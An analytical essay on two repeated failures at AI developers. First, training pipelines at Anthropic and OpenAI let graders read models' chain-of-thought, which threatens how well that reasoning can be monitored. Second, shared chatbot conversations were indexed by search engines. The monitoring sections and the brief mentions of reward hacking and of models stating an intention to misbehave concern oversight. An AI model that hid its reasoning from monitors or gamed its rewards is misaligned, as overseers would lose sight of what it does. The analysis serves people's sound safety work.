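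METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was still likely to work. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Because several causes were acting at once, a decline in monitorability in later models would not show how much harm the grading errors had done.

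### What each company knew, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warn against strong pressure on the reasoning |
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, after graders had seen its reasoning |
| July 2025 | Researchers from several developers sign the position paper |
| November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 Instant, the earliest affected model in its series |
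| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI announces its research on measuring monitorability |
| February 2026 | Anthropic reports the smaller error in Opus 4.6; by 24 February, staff can use an early Mythos Preview |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI publishes the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic discloses the larger error |
| 7 May 2026 | OpenAI discloses its error |

These dates show only when the affected training must have ended. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) came out 33 days before Anthropic disclosed the larger error, so OpenAI could not have used that disclosure to protect the model. Anthropic reported the smaller error a month before the card, which was probably too late to change much of the training. GPT-5.1 Instant had been out since November, before either disclosure.

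OpenAI knew about the danger from its own work. It had published the principle in March 2025, and its paper *Monitoring Monitorability* listed "accidental or indirect CoT pressure" as one reason that reasoning might become harder to monitor. At least one affected model was already in use when OpenAI announced the paper in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), 77 days before the GPT-5.4 Thinking card.

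Anthropic's April disclosure may have prompted OpenAI's search, but Redwood's review does not say so. OpenAI published 30 days after Anthropic. If the disclosure did prompt the search, OpenAI had to build the detector, scan old runs, retrain a model, run further experiments and show a draft to reviewers in that time. That is possible for a large company but very quick, so OpenAI may well have started earlier.

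Anthropic had a more specific warning from its own training, the smaller error it found in Opus 4.6. The larger error had already affected that model too, so a search for other places where graders could read the reasoning would probably have found it. How much this could have helped Mythos Preview depends on when staff noticed the smaller error and how far the new model's training had progressed. This is still the clearest sign of failed learning in the episode, because the warning came from inside the company and concerned the same kind of fault.

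### Poor procedures or an error to be expected

Redwood Research blamed Anthropic's procedures. It estimated that finding the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that a process to catch most such faults before training would have taken a couple of weeks of work. Redwood acknowledged that it was guessing about conditions inside Anthropic, but a simple calculation supports the first estimate.

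Suppose an inspector picks 100 training attempts at random and reads exactly what the grader received. If the reasoning is visible in 8% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. At the 1.5% that Redwood gives for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the chance is 78%. At 0.01%, the upper limit for Anthropic's smaller error, the chance is about 1%, and the inspector would need roughly 30,000 samples to raise it to 95%.

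Software is better suited to finding faults that rare. Redwood suggests changing the reasoning in a sample of transcripts while keeping everything else the same, then checking whether the score changes. If the score changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the reasoning is affecting the reward.

The error also seems likely wherever developers build complex training systems, because a transcript contains both the reasoning and the answer, and someone has to make sure that only the permitted parts reach the grader. Redwood suspected that Anthropic had many teams building environments in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking them all. If a company has 500 environments and each has an independent 1% chance of this fault, there is over a 99% chance that at least one has it. Careful teams would lower the 1%, but a company with thousands of environments could still expect a few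 faults.

OpenAI's case strengthens this argument, because two competitors made the same mistake within months of each other and neither is likely to have picked it up from the other. The common cause is that both companies train models with many separately built graders, which receive material from transcripts that also contain the model's reasoning.

But if an error is predictable, developers have reason to check for it. The calculation for 500 environments doesn't explain why faults last through several releases, only why they appear. Anthropic conceded that the errors it found while developing Mythos Preview reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Redwood's criticism is therefore fair, and it also applies to OpenAI, where the fault persisted from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

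Anthropic has a partial excuse that OpenAI lacks. Redwood notes that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning when it argued that its models were safe, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. OpenAI had made monitorability a prominent part of its safety research and had a policy against grading the reasoning, yet it still graded some of it. The policy did not prevent the error, because staff on every project had to apply it correctly. The automatic detector can find the error even when a team misapplies the policy.

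A monitorability test cannot replace such a detector. OpenAI has released data and code from its tests so that other developers can report comparable results. The tests are useful for measuring damage, but OpenAI's own monitorability score stayed steady while a grader was reading some of the reasoning, so another developer could have the same fault and still get a good score.

### What a developer's silence shows

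Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research criticized Anthropic and applauded OpenAI "for seemingly succeeding" in keeping pressure off its models' reasoning. Redwood had heard that OpenAI staff were working hard on this, and it noted that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave. Its example came from o3, which is not on the list of affected models. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 Thinking and other affected models when Redwood wrote this, so the observation may have been right about o3 but misleading about its successors.

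An invented example shows why the absence of a report is weak evidence that a developer doesn't have the fault. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers have the fault, and that each of those 50 has a 20% chance of finding and reporting it. Ten report it. Of the 90 that don't, 40 (44%) have the fault, which is only slightly below the original 50%. If all the developers instead ran a check that led to a report in 90% of faulty cases, 45 would report the fault, and only 5 of the remaining 55 (9%) would have it.

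The same reasoning applies to Google, Meta, xAI and any other developer that trains models to reason in writing. If one of them has reported neither the error nor a check for it, outsiders should not assume that it has done better than Anthropic or OpenAI, because it may not have looked. A developer that wants credit for avoiding the error could publish what its check examines, which training runs it covered, and how often it finds faults that staff have planted.

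## Shared chatbot conversations in search results, 2023 to 2026

Between September 2023 and July 2026, search engines listed conversations that people had shared from chatbots made by Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Many of these people had apparently meant to show a conversation only to a friend or colleague. Anyone with a search engine could have found this failure, whereas outsiders learned of the grading errors only because Anthropic and OpenAI looked for and reported them.

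The fault was in the companies' websites, not their models, and website owners already had a standard way to prevent it. This makes it easier to argue for failed learning here than in the other cases.

### How a shared conversation gets into a search engine

A conversation with a chatbot is normally visible only to the person who had it. When that person clicks the share button, the company copies the conversation so far to a new page with its own web address. The address may contain a long random string that nobody could guess, but the page has no password, so anyone with the address can open it.

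Search engines find pages with a *crawler*, a program that follows links and reads the pages they lead to. They then add pages to an *index*, the list from which they draw results. If someone posts the address of a shared conversation on a public forum, a crawler can find it, and by default the search engine will list the conversation like any other page.

A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list addresses that crawlers should not open. But Google's *Introduction to robots.txt* warns that this does not keep a page out of search results. If another site links to the page, Google can list its address without opening it. The result has no description, but clicking it still opens the conversation.

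To keep the page out, the owner can use a *noindex* instruction, which is either a header that the server sends with the page or one line in the page's code:

`<meta name="robots" content="noindex">`

Once Google's crawler reads a noindex instruction, Google drops the page from its results entirely, even if other sites link to it. However, the crawler has to open the page to see the instruction, according to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*. If robots.txt blocks the page, the crawler never reads the noindex, so using both is no better than using robots.txt alone.

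| Blocked in robots.txt | Has noindex | What Google can list if another site links to the page |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The page and its text |
| Yes | No | The address |
| No | Yes | Nothing, once the crawler has read the page |
| Yes | Yes | The address |

### Six exposures at five companies

| First report | Product | Conversations found | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Google's Bard | Unknown | Google blocked crawlers about a day later |
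| June 2025 | Meta AI | Unknown | Meta still allowed indexing in August |
| Late July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT | Over 4,500, later nearly 100,000 | OpenAI removed the option within days |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI's Grok | Over 370,000 | xAI had reportedly deleted the feature by September |
| September 2025 | Anthropic's Claude | Just under 600 | The conversations disappeared from the results |
| 25 July 2026 | Claude again | Over 200 | The conversations disappeared from Google within two days |

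The counts are rough because reporters made them at different times and by different methods. The Grok figure and the lower ChatGPT figure come from *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025). The Next Web's *Anthropic says your leaked Claude chats are working as intended* gives the higher ChatGPT figure and the 2025 figure for Claude. *Think before you link* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites the 2026 figure for Claude but notes that the total number of affected users is unknown. Bing was still showing about 612 results for shared Claude chats when WIRED checked.

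#### Bard and Meta AI

Gagan Ghotra, a search consultant, noticed the Bard conversations in Google search results. Ghotra told a Google researcher that most users would expect only people with the link to see a shared chat, VentureBeat reported. Bard's wording encouraged that expectation by telling users that anyone with the link could view the conversation. The indexed chats went back to July 2023, according to Hackread's *Google Indexed Trove of Bard AI User Chats in Search Results* (2023).

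Google said it had not intended search engines to index the chats. Willison (2023) explained that Bard's share pages were not setting noindex correctly. Schwartz reported in *Google to block Bard's shared chats from showing in Google Search* that the Bard team responded by blocking the pages in robots.txt. The response was quick, but robots.txt is a weaker way to keep pages out of search results than noindex.

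Meta's share feature published conversations to a public feed inside its app, and Google indexed them too. Nolan writes that many users did not realise they were posting to a feed.

#### ChatGPT and Grok

OpenAI gave users more of a choice. After clicking "Share", they could tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (David, 2025) quotes a news report saying that a caveat about search engines appeared below the box in smaller, lighter text. Fast Company, which broke the story, noted that shared links were not meant to appear in search by default.

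OpenAI first defended the label as "sufficiently clear". Within days it removed the option, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said the option had given people too many chances to share things by accident. Morris (2025), in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, quotes Stuckey calling the option a "short-lived experiment" to help people find useful conversations.

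Grok had no such box and no disclaimer. Nolan reports that xAI automatically published the shared links on Grok's website and left them open to search engines. Crawlers could find a conversation even if nobody had posted its link elsewhere, which probably helps explain why Grok's total was so high. The conversations included medical questions, business details and at least one password. xAI did not immediately respond to Nolan. After Claude's first exposure, MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* reported that the feature was gone.

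#### Claude, twice

When Forbes found Claude conversations in search results in September 2025, Anthropic said that it gave search engines no directory of shared chats and blocked their crawlers, and that the conversations were visible only because users had posted the links online. The small number of conversations fits this account. Some chats will become searchable even if users post few of their links publicly. For example, if users share 100,000 conversations and one link in 200 ends up on a public page, crawlers can find 500 conversations.

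In July 2026 a Reddit user showed that searching Google for "site:claude.ai/share" brought up a long list of conversations. One contained a medical report on a named patient, and others exposed the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet and the phone numbers of primary-school children. The search also worked for artifacts, the documents and small apps that people make with Claude. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* reported that artifacts still appeared in Google's results on the Monday, after the conversations had disappeared from them.

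### How much time each company had

The exposure of Bard conversations became publicly known 22 months before that of ChatGPT conversations. Any company that offered a share button after September 2023 could have learned from the Bard case that people misunderstand share links and that search engines index the shared pages.

It is also easier to judge whether a company had time to act than it is with a fault that arises in training. A company can add noindex to its share pages on any day, and it applies to old conversations as well as new ones. Google took about a day to change Bard's pages. xAI had about three weeks between the reports about ChatGPT and those about Grok.

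Those three weeks probably came too late to prevent all of Grok's exposure, because the 370,000 conversations had likely built up over a longer period. A prompt response could still have kept new pages out of the index and begun to remove the old ones. Removal can be slow, since Google's crawler may take months to revisit an unimportant page, but site owners can ask Google to remove pages sooner. Bard's exposure had given xAI a much earlier warning.

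Anthropic had about ten months between Claude's two exposures. Some of the conversations found in 2026 were only weeks old, so Anthropic had kept creating pages that search engines could list long after Forbes told it about the problem.

### Musk's post about ChatGPT

There is direct evidence that xAI knew about ChatGPT's exposure, whereas in most cases of repeated failure outsiders have to infer what a company knew from what others had published. While the exposure was in the news, Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, used the incident to promote Grok as an alternative, posting "Grok FTW" ("for the win"). Forbes reported Grok's exposure within weeks.

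The post shows that Musk, the head of xAI, knew of the warning and thought it important enough to use against a competitor. It does not show that he knew how Grok's share pages worked, or that anyone asked the engineers who did. But he was advertising Grok by pointing to a competitor's privacy failure, so he had an obvious reason to check whether Grok had the same fault, and anyone at xAI could have checked with one search.

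It is not publicly known whether xAI staff checked if search engines could index the shared pages. If they did and left the pages open, xAI knowingly accepted the exposure. If nobody checked, this is a very clear example of failed learning, because the warning was recent and specific and the fix would have taken little work.

Anthropic's knowledge of the problem is even better documented, because its spokesperson answered questions about the first exposure. The company's 2026 statement repeated much of the earlier one but left out the claim that it blocked crawlers.

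### Why Anthropic's block did not work

Anthropic had kept the block. WIRED found from an archived copy that Claude's robots.txt file had covered shared chats since at least September 2025. The first exposure had already shown that such a block was not enough, for reasons given in Google's guidance.

Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* reports that the shared Claude chat pages sent a header equivalent to noindex when its reporter checked on 27 July 2026, but robots.txt stopped Google's crawler from reading it. An independent consultant, Daniel Glover, had reported the same conflict a day earlier. Several news outlets reported that month, less exactly, that the pages had no noindex instruction. Claude's robots.txt file did not list artifact addresses, and the Search Engine Journal reporter did not check whether artifact pages had a noindex instruction.

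The reporter could not tell whether the header had been there before that weekend. If Anthropic added it only after the Reddit post, it had left a known problem inadequately fixed for ten months. If the header was older, Anthropic had tried to apply the right fix and made a technical mistake. The second is more forgivable, but in either case someone could have found the problem by running the Reddit user's search once a month.

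Anthropic did not explain why the conversations then disappeared from Google. It may have asked Google to remove them, since the crawler still could not read the header.

### What the fix could and could not do

Noindex has almost no drawback for someone who wants to send a conversation to a friend, because the link still works. Its effect is also easy to verify, and Google's crawler does not look for ways around it. Reward hacking has no comparable fix, since repairing thousands of training tasks is expensive and agents may find new exploits.

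A noindex tag does not make a page private, because some crawlers ignore it and it has no effect on copies. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reported that a researcher found more than 130,000 conversations with these and other chatbots on the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages. Hiru News reported that people also saved and circulated many of the Claude conversations before they disappeared from Google.

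A warning label is a weaker fix. ChatGPT's users had to tick a box to make a conversation searchable, but OpenAI still concluded that too many were sharing things by accident. By August 2025, other companies could have learned that explaining the risk was not enough.

Requiring readers to sign in protects a conversation better than relying on search engines to follow instructions. Anthropic already did this for business customers, who could share chats only within their own organisation, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*. Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people* now describes inviting people by email as the default for everyone. A forwarded invitation won't open for anyone else. Sharing this way is less convenient because the recipient needs a Claude account.

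### Ordinary web design or a product choice

A common cause explains how the problem began. All five companies put shared conversations on ordinary web pages, which search engines index unless the owner opts out. A team could easily assume that an unguessable address is private and forget that people post links. Teams could make this mistake independently, much as several students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same error about angles.

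This is a good explanation for Bard, the first known case. It is weaker for the later cases, because the default is easy to change. The Next Web points out that Google Docs has a very similar share feature without the same exposure.

Some of the indexing was deliberate. OpenAI built an option for making conversations searchable, and Meta built a public feed. This can be useful, since people may learn from one another's conversations, but others may exploit it. Marketers, for example, discussed using Grok's public pages to promote their businesses.

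A repeated failure is better described as a product choice when the company knows what will happen, could easily prevent it, and prefers to let it continue. The best evidence is what the company does after people complain. By that standard, Google made a mistake with Bard, while OpenAI made a choice and then reversed it. Nolan, citing Business Insider, reports that Meta still allowed search engines to index shared conversations in August 2025, after news coverage of both its own users' confusion and the exposure of shared ChatGPT conversations. Meta's decision is therefore hard to attribute to ignorance. People can criticise it for putting users' privacy at risk, but better information from competitors would probably not have changed it.

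Anthropic's position is harder to classify. The company says that people who share a conversation make it public, and that links sent only in private messages do not reach search results. The Next Web summarised this as the feature "working as intended", but the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*, described Anthropic's position as being "that it's not their problem".

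Anthropic is right that a page without a password is public, and it can't stop users from posting links. But any recipient can post a link too, not just the user who shared the conversation. TechSpot noted that users of Claude's share button were told "anyone with the link" could see the chat, but were not clearly warned about search engines. Many people would take that phrase to mean only the people they had sent the link to.

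Anthropic's own precautions are another reason to describe its second exposure as failed learning rather than a product choice. By blocking crawlers and sending a noindex header, Anthropic evidently tried to keep the pages out of search results, but it did not check that it had succeeded. Its current help page, *Public links for shared chats*, advises users to "treat a public link as public" and says that every shared page carries noindex, which will work only if Anthropic also lets crawlers read the pages.
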